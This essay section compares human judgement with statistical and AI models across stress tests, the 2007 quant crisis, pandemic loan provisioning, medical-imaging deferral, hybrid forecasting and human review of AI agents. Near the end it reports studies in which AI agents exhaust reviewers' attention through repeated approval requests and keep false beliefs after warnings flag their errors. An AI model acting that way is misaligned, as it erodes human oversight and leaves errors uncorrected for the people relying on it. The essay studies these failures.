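Stress tests rely on people to imagine events that are missing from the models' data. The Federal Reserve happened to publish a set of severe scenarios on 6 February 2020, just before the pandemic reached the markets. The table compares some of the scenarios' assumptions with the largest peak-to-trough movements in the first quarter. Both sets of figures come from Abboud and colleagues.

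| | Severe scenario | First quarter of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 10-year Treasury yield | −0.60 points | −1.34 points |
| S&P 500 stock index | −26% | −34% |
| US crude oil | −32% | −67% |
| Gold | +11% | −13% |
| Extra yield on top-rated municipal bonds | +0.28 points | +2.15 points |
| Cost of insuring investment-grade company debt | +433% | +247% |
| Commercial-mortgage securities | −44% | −12% |

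The scenario was too mild for stocks, oil and government bonds, and far too mild for municipal bonds. It was too harsh for company debt and commercial mortgages, and gold moved in the opposite direction to the scenario. A bank that treated the scenario as an upper limit on losses would have been safe or badly exposed depending on what it held. These are not forecast errors in the ordinary sense, because the scenario was not meant to predict the next crisis.

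### The quantitative funds of August 2007

Hedge funds that trade by formula had a crisis before most of the banks did. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, studied funds that buy some stocks and bet against an equal value of others, so that general market moves should cancel out. Several of these funds lost more in the week of 6 August than they ever had before. Press reports put month-to-date losses at 5 to 30 percent for some of the most consistently profitable ones. The chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Nobody would ever see even one such day if daily returns followed a bell curve, so the estimated standard deviation was far too small.

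The funds kept their positions secret, so Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy of the same general kind. Each day it buys the stocks that did worse than average the day before and bets against those that did better, with weights

weight of a stock = −(its return yesterday − average return yesterday) / N

where N is the number of stocks. If the average stock rose 1 percent and one stock fell 3 percent, that stock gets a weight of 4 percent divided by N. The strategy makes money when yesterday's differences partly reverse.

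It lost 1.16 percent on Tuesday 7 August, 2.83 percent on Wednesday and 2.86 percent on Thursday. The total loss of 6.85 percent was 7.6 standard deviations, based on its volatility in 2006. On Friday it gained 5.92 percent. Funds that borrowed to enlarge their positions multiplied these losses and gains.

Khandani and Lo suggest that one or more large funds had to sell their holdings quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments. These sales moved prices against every fund with similar holdings, and those funds then sold as well. *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2010) used more detailed data and found that the episode began in July and lasted until the end of the year, and that firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell began withdrawing their money on 8 August. Both studies rely on simulated trading, and Khandani and Lo describe the hypotheses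 in the earlier one as tentative.

A program monitoring the general market would have given no warning on the first two days, when the S&P 500 rose by 0.62 and 1.44 percent and the VIX fell. But the simulated strategy's average daily return had fallen from 1.38 percent in 1995 to 0.13 percent in 2007, more money had entered the business, and funds had borrowed more to keep up their profits. A manager could have concluded from these facts that the strategy was fragile, but could not have used them to predict the week of the losses, because they had been true for years. The people at the fund that was about to sell probably had the best private information, and they had every reason not to share it.

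Almost all the losses on 7 and 8 August were at funds using quantitative methods. Managers who chose stocks themselves mostly escaped because they held different stocks, which required no foresight, so their escape does not show that human judgement was better. Funds with large bets on credit had already suffered that summer, and one of them, Sowood, lost more than half its value in July.

### Did it pay to switch the models off?

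Many of the affected funds reduced their positions during the week and so missed part of Friday's recovery. The table shows what different decisions would have cost, based on the daily returns that Khandani and Lo published for their simulated strategy. It adds up the returns from 7 to 31 August, without borrowing or trading costs.

| Decision | Back on from 13 August | Off for the rest of the month |
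|---|---|---|
| Never switch off | +1.8% | +1.8% |
| Switch off after the first bad day | +1.5% | −1.2% |
| Switch off after the second | −1.3% | −4.0% |
| Switch off after the third | −4.2% | −6.9% |

Even the fastest reaction gained nothing, because a manager who stopped after Tuesday avoided losses of 5.69 percent on the next two days but missed a gain of 5.92 percent on Friday. Waiting for more evidence made the outcome worse, because most of the loss had already happened by then.

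A fund with borrowed money faced a harder choice. If it held four dollars of positions for every dollar of its investors' money, it would have lost about 27 percent of that money in three days. Its lenders might have demanded repayment on Thursday night, and if it could not survive until Friday, it would have missed Friday's gain. Reducing risk could therefore be sensible even for a manager who expected prices to recover. But when many managers did so, their sales added to the losses they were trying to avoid.

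A fair test must also include occasions when switching the model off was unnecessary, such as August 1998. Russia defaulted on its government bonds on 17 August, and a worldwide rush to safe investments followed, which ruined the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management. A manager who knew only that markets were in crisis had strong reason to distrust a model built on normal times. Yet the same simulated strategy's returns from 18 August to 11 September add up to about 18 percent before trading costs, which were substantial in those years. A manager who switched the model off for those weeks would have missed all of these returns, more than a third of which came on a single day, 1 September.

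Two episodes and one simulated strategy can't establish a general rule, but they show why a record of the times managers stopped trading before a crash would be misleading by itself. Managers can tell people about those times, but when they stop before an ordinary or profitable month, they usually have no loss to explain and may not remember stopping as an error.

### Recession risk and its two meanings

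Growth-at-risk applies the idea of VaR to a whole economy. It is the growth rate that the economy is expected to fall below in only a stated share of years, such as one in twenty. If growth follows a bell curve with an average of 2 percent and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, growth-at-risk at the 5 percent level is 2 − 1.64 × 2 = −1.3 percent.

An economist might notice that this figure gets worse when credit is scarce and share prices are falling. That could be true for two different reasons:

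| | Average growth | Standard deviation | Growth-at-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions | 2.0% | 2.0 | −1.3% |
| Tight credit lowers the average | 1.0% | 2.0 | −2.3% |
| Tight credit widens the spread | 2.0% | 2.6 | −2.3% |

In the second row, the economist should lower the ordinary forecast, and a finance ministry should expect less tax revenue. In the third, the economist should only widen the range around the forecast, and the ministry should hold a larger reserve. Growth-at-risk is the same in both rows, so the ministry can't use it alone to choose between these responses.

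Data may not settle the question either, because recessions are rare. With ten independent years of tight credit on record, the standard error would be about 0.6 for the average and 0.5 for the standard deviation. The differences in the table, 1.0 and 0.6, are less than twice their standard errors, so the economist couldn't be confident of either explanation. This is less of a problem with daily trading data, which is one reason volatility models are easier to test than recession warnings.

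### Loan losses in the pandemic

Banks have to set money aside for loans they expect to go bad, and they base the amount partly on economic forecasts. In April 2020, JPMorgan Chase (2020) reported credit costs of $8.3 billion for the first quarter, including $6.8 billion added to its reserves for future losses. BNP Paribas' *Second Amendment to the 2019 Universal Registration Document* attributes €502 million of the bank's credit costs to the health crisis, mainly for losses it expected but had not yet suffered.

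Models trained on earlier recessions could overestimate loan defaults when governments supported incomes during lockdowns. Suppose a model has learned that each additional percentage point of unemployment raises the share of loans that go bad by 0.3 points. If lockdowns raise unemployment by 8 points, the model predicts an increase of 2.4 points. But if the government replaces much of people's lost income, they may keep up their payments, and the increase might be only 0.8 points. A banker who has read about the support programme has relevant information that the model does not use.

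The same banker also has reasons to expect more losses than the model predicts. The model has no data on restaurants and airlines that must close for months, and the support might end before jobs return. Private information can therefore justify adjusting the prediction up or down, and the size of the adjustment depends on political decisions that nobody has made yet. This case is more like the shop manager's sudden run on pasta than Meehl's broken leg.

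Nobody can tell from the banks' totals whether bankers' judgement improved on the models, because each total combines what a model calculated with whatever managers added or removed. An auditor would need the model's figure, the managers' adjustment and the losses that followed, because managers can be right to add something and still add too much.

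## Trials of complete hybrid systems

Unlike the banks' totals, experiments can compare how well a person alone, a model alone, and the two together do on the same task. If people can use their doubts about a model well, the pair should do better than either alone.

### Person, model and both together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that included all three measurements. It reports their 370 results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.2 means the combination scored 2 points lower.

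On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Person better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than person | −0.54 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating text, images or other content | +0.19 (not statistically significant) |

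Part of the overall shortfall may come from the method, because the better of two measured averages is often inflated by chance. With 50 participants in each condition, however, this bias would account for less than 0.1.

One experiment in the collection used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent, and people with the AI 69 percent. On pictures of birds, the figures were 73, 81 and 90 percent. People with the AI made 17 fewer errors per 100 bird pictures than the AI alone, so they must have corrected at least 17 of its 27 errors. On the reviews, they introduced more errors than they corrected.

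Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. This may be because someone who recognises a bird can see that the AI has misidentified it, even if they couldn't have predicted the error.

In more than 95 percent of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the averages mostly describe cases where people were free to override the AI. Telling people how confident the AI was, or giving them an explanation, made no significant difference. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average was 0.22, but too uncertain to rule out a loss.

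The pattern has persisted with newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier collection. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone (−0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so the rest cannot show whether adding a person improved on the AI. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the figures are less certain than those from 2024. Systems that divided the work between person and AI did better, but they may also have differed from the others in other ways.

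### Radiologists with an accurate model

In an experiment that Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues reported in 2023, professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI model's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The model was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not raise their average accuracy, whereas seeing the clinical history did. Confident predictions improved the radiologists' accuracy and uncertain ones reduced it, which helps explain why the average did not rise.

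Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the model's prediction too little weight relative to their own reading, and they treated the two as independent evidence. Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has an 80 percent chance of pneumonia, and the model also gives 80 percent. If the two estimates were independent and half of such patients had pneumonia, the odds would be 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or about 94 percent. But if both estimates come from the same shadow in the same image, the model's adds no information and the probability is still 80 percent.

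Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can overcome these mistakes, it is usually best to give each case either to the model alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see the model's prediction.

### Learning when to defer

Learned deferral uses past cases to decide who should handle each new one. In its simplest form it has four steps:

1. Collect past cases with the model's score, the expert's own answer and the true outcome.
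2. Group the cases by the model's score, and count how often the model and the expert were right in each group.
3. For a new case, find its group and use the answer of whichever was right more often.
4. Test the rule on cases that played no part in step 2.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 mammograms, where the score is the model's estimate of the chance of cancer:

| Model's score | Cases | Model right | Radiologist right | Who decides |
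|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 700 | 693 | 679 | Model |
| 10 to 60% | 200 | 140 | 170 | Radiologist |
| Above 60% | 100 | 90 | 88 | Model |
| Total | 1,000 | 923 | 937 | |

Under this rule, 953 answers are right, more than the model or the radiologist achieves alone, and the radiologist reads only 200 images. Scores in the middle group flag 60 of the model's 77 errors, with a precision of only 30 percent. Handing these images to the radiologist still helps, because the radiologist is right on 85 percent of them and the model on 70 percent. The choice for the highest scores is less certain, because a difference between 90 and 88 correct answers in 100 cases could easily be chance. A real screening programme would also have to count a missed cancer as worse than a false alarm.

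CoDoC, a system from Google DeepMind and Google Research, applies this idea to medical images. It leaves the existing AI model unchanged and learns how the model's accuracy compares with the clinician's at different confidence scores (Maginative, *Google Proposes CoDoC, a Medical AI that Knows When to Defer*). Google DeepMind (2023) reports that, on a large set of British mammograms, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25 percent compared with the usual procedure, in which two radiologists read each image and a further opinion settles disagreements. CoDoC missed no more cancers than that procedure and reduced the clinicians' workload by 66 percent.

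The researchers calculated these figures from old records. Clinicians had already read every image in the ordinary way, and the researchers worked out the results if CoDoC had chosen between their answers and the AI's. In actual use, radiologists would receive mainly the images that the AI classified with low confidence. Either knowing this or seeing cancer more often than before could change how they read. Google DeepMind describes the settings as hypothetical.

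The Swedish MASAI trial tested a related design prospectively. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, with two radiologists per mammogram, or to screening in which an AI's risk score determined whether one radiologist or two read the image. In results published in 2025, screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the standard group, and radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings in the AI group. Results from 2026 cover cancers found between screenings, some of which the radiologists had missed. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, a difference that could be due to chance.

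The trial is strong evidence for the system as a whole but weaker evidence for routing mammograms by score. Radiologists in the AI group also saw the score and the AI's marks on suspicious areas, which may account for much of the increase in detected cancers. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial did not test letting the AI decide alone.

### A forecasting trial without warnings

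The SAGE trial tested a hybrid system that needed no warnings about individual forecasts. Over eight months in 2019, 1,085 people forecast the answers to 398 questions on subjects such as elections, disease outbreaks and oil prices (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023, *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events*). Of these, 547 used SAGE, where most could see a statistical model's forecasts for some questions. The other 538 used a separate website without any model. On a scale from 0 (best) to 2, SAGE's best method of combining forecasts had a Brier score of 0.3065, about 10 percent better than the 0.3398 of the best method on the other website.

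SAGE combined people's forecasts with a model's by weighted averaging. The model's forecast counted as much as those of eight people of average skill on questions with a series of past data, and as much as those of four on other questions. If 24 such people had answered a question with past data, the model had a quarter of the weight, and if only two had answered, it had 80 percent. The model's share depended on how many people had answered, how recently they had done so and how skilled they were, but not on how likely the model was to be wrong about that question.

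To see how this can help, suppose that on each of two questions the model gives "yes" a 90 percent chance and the crowd gives it 30 percent. The answer turns out to be yes to one question and no to the other. The table gives the squared errors, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Forecast | Answer is yes | Answer is no | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| Crowd, 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
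| Equal average, 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Better forecast each time | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

The average isn't the best forecast on either question, but it has the lowest error across both because it avoids the worst misses. Someone who could tell in advance which forecast to trust would do far better, with an error of 0.05. Averaging doesn't require that ability, but it achieves only a small part of the possible improvement.

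Benjamin and colleagues looked for ways to predict when the model would do worse than people, and found little. The people and the best model often did well on different questions, with a correlation of only 0.3 between their scores, so knowing which to trust on each question could have helped a lot. But no feature of the questions or the data clearly identified those where the model would do worse. Near the end of the trial, an assessor could identify model forecasts that were clearly worse than giving every answer the same probability, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.69. The assessor might have been useful for filtering forecasts, but the trial ended before anyone could use it that way.

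Most of the model's bad forecasts came from faulty data. Some organisations, for instance, changed past figures when they published new ones. Checking the inputs could have revealed these errors, as it could have revealed the wrong scores at the child-welfare hotline. But finding them usually meant rebuilding the data by hand, which is impractical for hundreds of questions.

The model's contribution to SAGE's success is uncertain. SAGE's best method used forecasts from both groups of people, so it had about twice as many forecasters as the other website. Benjamin and colleagues calculate that SAGE would have kept about 97 percent of its advantage if it had combined the human forecasts in the same way but not added the model's at the end. But many of those people had seen the model's forecasts, so the model may have contributed more than the remaining 3 percent. On questions covered by the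 strongest model, combined forecasts from people who had seen model forecasts scored 6 percent better than those from people who had not, and adding the model's forecasts to the average improved scores by another 2 to 3 percent. Neither gain was statistically significant. Among individuals, only the more skilled forecasters benefited from seeing the model's forecasts.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his forecasting tournaments, says he took the opposite approach in one tournament and fell from second place to about 35th because he adjusted an algorithm's forecasts. This is only an anecdote, since one ranking depends partly on luck and a forecaster whose adjustments helped would have had no such fall to report.

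AI forecasters have improved since the SAGE trial, and one has now become the first AI to win a seasonal Metaculus Cup, a contest in which people also compete. Most people would forecast less accurately than such a system, and in the 2024 synthesis, combinations of people and AI lost accuracy when the people were weaker than the AI. But people may still have private information about a particular question.

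### What each design requires

These systems differ in what somebody has to predict about the model's errors.

| Design | What someone must predict | Result if the prediction is useless |
|---|---|---|
| Free override | Which answers are wrong, and what the right ones are | No limit on the harm except the person's restraint |
| Limited adjustment | The direction of the error, and roughly its size | Each forecast gets worse by no more than the limit |
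| Averaging | Only how good each forecaster is overall | Squared error no higher than the weighted average of the two |
| Learned deferral | Which of the two is more often right on similar cases | Cases go to the weaker judge |

Letting people make limited adjustments to a model's forecasts is partly a way to persuade them to use the model. In experiments published in 2018, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could change its forecasts, even slightly. People who had this option also forecast better, mainly because they relied on the algorithm rather than their own judgment. For this reason, SAGE let some users adjust the model's settings and forecasts, but Benjamin and colleagues report that these users rarely did so and that the option did not clearly help.

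A limit on adjustments also restricts how much a person can improve a prediction. Suppose a model predicts students' exam scores and a teacher may change each prediction by up to 5 points. A bad adjustment then adds at most 5 points to the error. But if the model misses by 40 points because a student has been ill for months, a teacher who knows this can reduce the error only to 35. A limit therefore suits a model with many small errors that people can partly correct. It works poorly for large, rare errors of the broken-leg kind, unless the teacher may exceed it by citing a fact that someone else can check.

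Deferral is better suited to large errors if they occur in recognisable groups, because the expert's answer completely replaces the model's. But the deferral rule learns from past cases, so it can't account for a new kind of error. After the town's cinema closes, the rule would keep accepting the model's forecasts for regular visitors until enough of them had been wrong. Of these designs, only free override lets a person act fully on such news at once, but in most experiments people also overrode the model when they had no information of this kind.

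### Reviewing the work of AI agents

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps, such as searching records and making calculations. Companies that use agents want to know how much of the work a person must check. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 16 agents and 750 questions about hospital patients. One question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan.

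Each agent gave an answer and stated its confidence, and answers with confidence below a threshold would go to a clinician. The researchers chose each agent's threshold using half of the cases and tested it on the other half. To pass, the agent and clinician together had to be right at least 76 percent of the time, with a margin for chance. Two of the agents, based on Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, were almost equally accurate without review.

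| | Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Right without review | 72.5% | 72.8% |
| Area under the ROC curve for stated confidence | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Answers sent to review | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| Estimated accuracy after review | 85.6% | 82.8% |
| Lowest reviewer accuracy that would still pass | 68% | 81% |

GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review than Sonnet 5. Chatrath and colleagues attribute the difference to Sonnet 5's stated confidence, which separated right answers from wrong ones better than GPT-5.4's did. By the published figures, about 84 percent of Sonnet 5's unreviewed answers were right, compared with 78 percent of GPT-5.4's.

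Selecting answers for clinician review by stated confidence, rather than at random, added an estimated 8 percentage points to accuracy for Sonnet 5 and 3 for GPT-5.4. If clinicians had reviewed the same number of randomly chosen answers, accuracy after review would have been about 78 percent for Sonnet 5 and 80 percent for GPT-5.4. These estimates assume that the agents were equally accurate in both halves of the data.

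No clinician reviewed these answers. The calculation assumes reviewers are right 90 percent of the time, on hard cases as well as easy ones. If they were right on only 75 percent of the cases they received, Sonnet 5 would still pass and GPT-5.4 would not.

The share of answers sent to review at a single target is also a rough measure. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence predicted its errors better, yet 61.9 percent of Qwen's answers needed review, compared with 33.9 percent of MiniMax's. Agents tend to repeat the same few confidence values, so a small change in the threshold can send a large group of answers to review. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five values and could meet the target only if a clinician reviewed every answer.

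Disagreement between two agents can also direct reviewers to likely errors. *EviSearch* (2026) describes a system that extracts clinical trial results into tables and flags the 15.6 percent of cells with the strongest signs of disagreement. These cells contained about 40 percent of the errors. Reviewing them raised accuracy from 91.7 to 95.2 percent, while reviewing the same number of cells at random raised it to 93.0 percent. Random review would give that result if reviewers corrected every error they saw and introduced none, so real reviewers would probably gain less from either method. To reach 98 percent accuracy, reviewers would have to check 63.4 percent of all cells.

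Human reviewers can also work with an AI. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) compared people, an AI judge, and the two together at assessing whether two business agents had completed their tasks. For one agent, the AI judge was right 75.6 percent of the time, people 67.9 percent, and the two together 82.1 percent. For the other, people and the AI judge were each right 75.0 percent of the time alone and 81.7 percent together. Most experiments fail to find such complementarity, and the evidence for it here is thin. The published percentages fit samples of 78 and 120 cases, so the pair was right on only about five and eight more cases than the AI judge alone, and the comparison was not a controlled trial.

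### When errors become rare

More accurate models make the reviewer's task harder. For a reviewer who is right 90 percent of the time, whether or not the model is, the break-even precision is 10 percent. If the model errs on 27 percent of all cases, as those two agents did, even a random selection exceeds this. The warning has to do more as the model improves:

| Model's error rate | How much more common errors must be among flagged answers |
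|---|---|
| 5% | 2 times |
| 1% | 10 times |
| 0.1% | 100 times |

A reviewer can avoid some of this difficulty by changing an answer only when she finds a definite mistake. But she must then pay close attention to a long series of correct answers. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. As a machine takes over more of the work, its operators lose the practice and knowledge of the situation they need when it fails.

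In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that AI agents make this worse. An agent may ask for permission many times during a task, and its user gets used to clicking "approve" without reading. The agent also produces plans, searches and intermediate results faster than anyone can check them. Mitchell and colleagues propose rotating reviewers, adding deliberate pauses at important steps, and having people keep practising the underlying work. Their position paper gives reasons from earlier research to expect these measures to help, but it does not test them.

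A correct warning helps only if someone acts on it properly. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 68 of them, evidence against the mistake appeared before the run ended, but the agents acted on it in only 7. An agent or a checking tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but the response never fully removed the error. Typically, the agents made a new plan but kept the false belief that had caused the error. The sample contains only failed runs, so it leaves out any warning that rescued a run. Another AI model classified the runs, without a systematic human check.

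Rare errors also make it hard to tell whether a reviewer is still effective. If she checks 100 answers a day and one in 1,000 is wrong, she sees an error about every ten working days. Her employer might need 20 errors to tell a reviewer who catches 90 percent from one who catches half, which would take 200 working days to collect. Even then, the employer would have to learn about the errors she missed. Planting known errors among the answers would give a result much sooner and keep her in practice. But the employer can plant only the kinds of error that someone has already thought of, so her score may be a poor guide to how she would handle a new kind.
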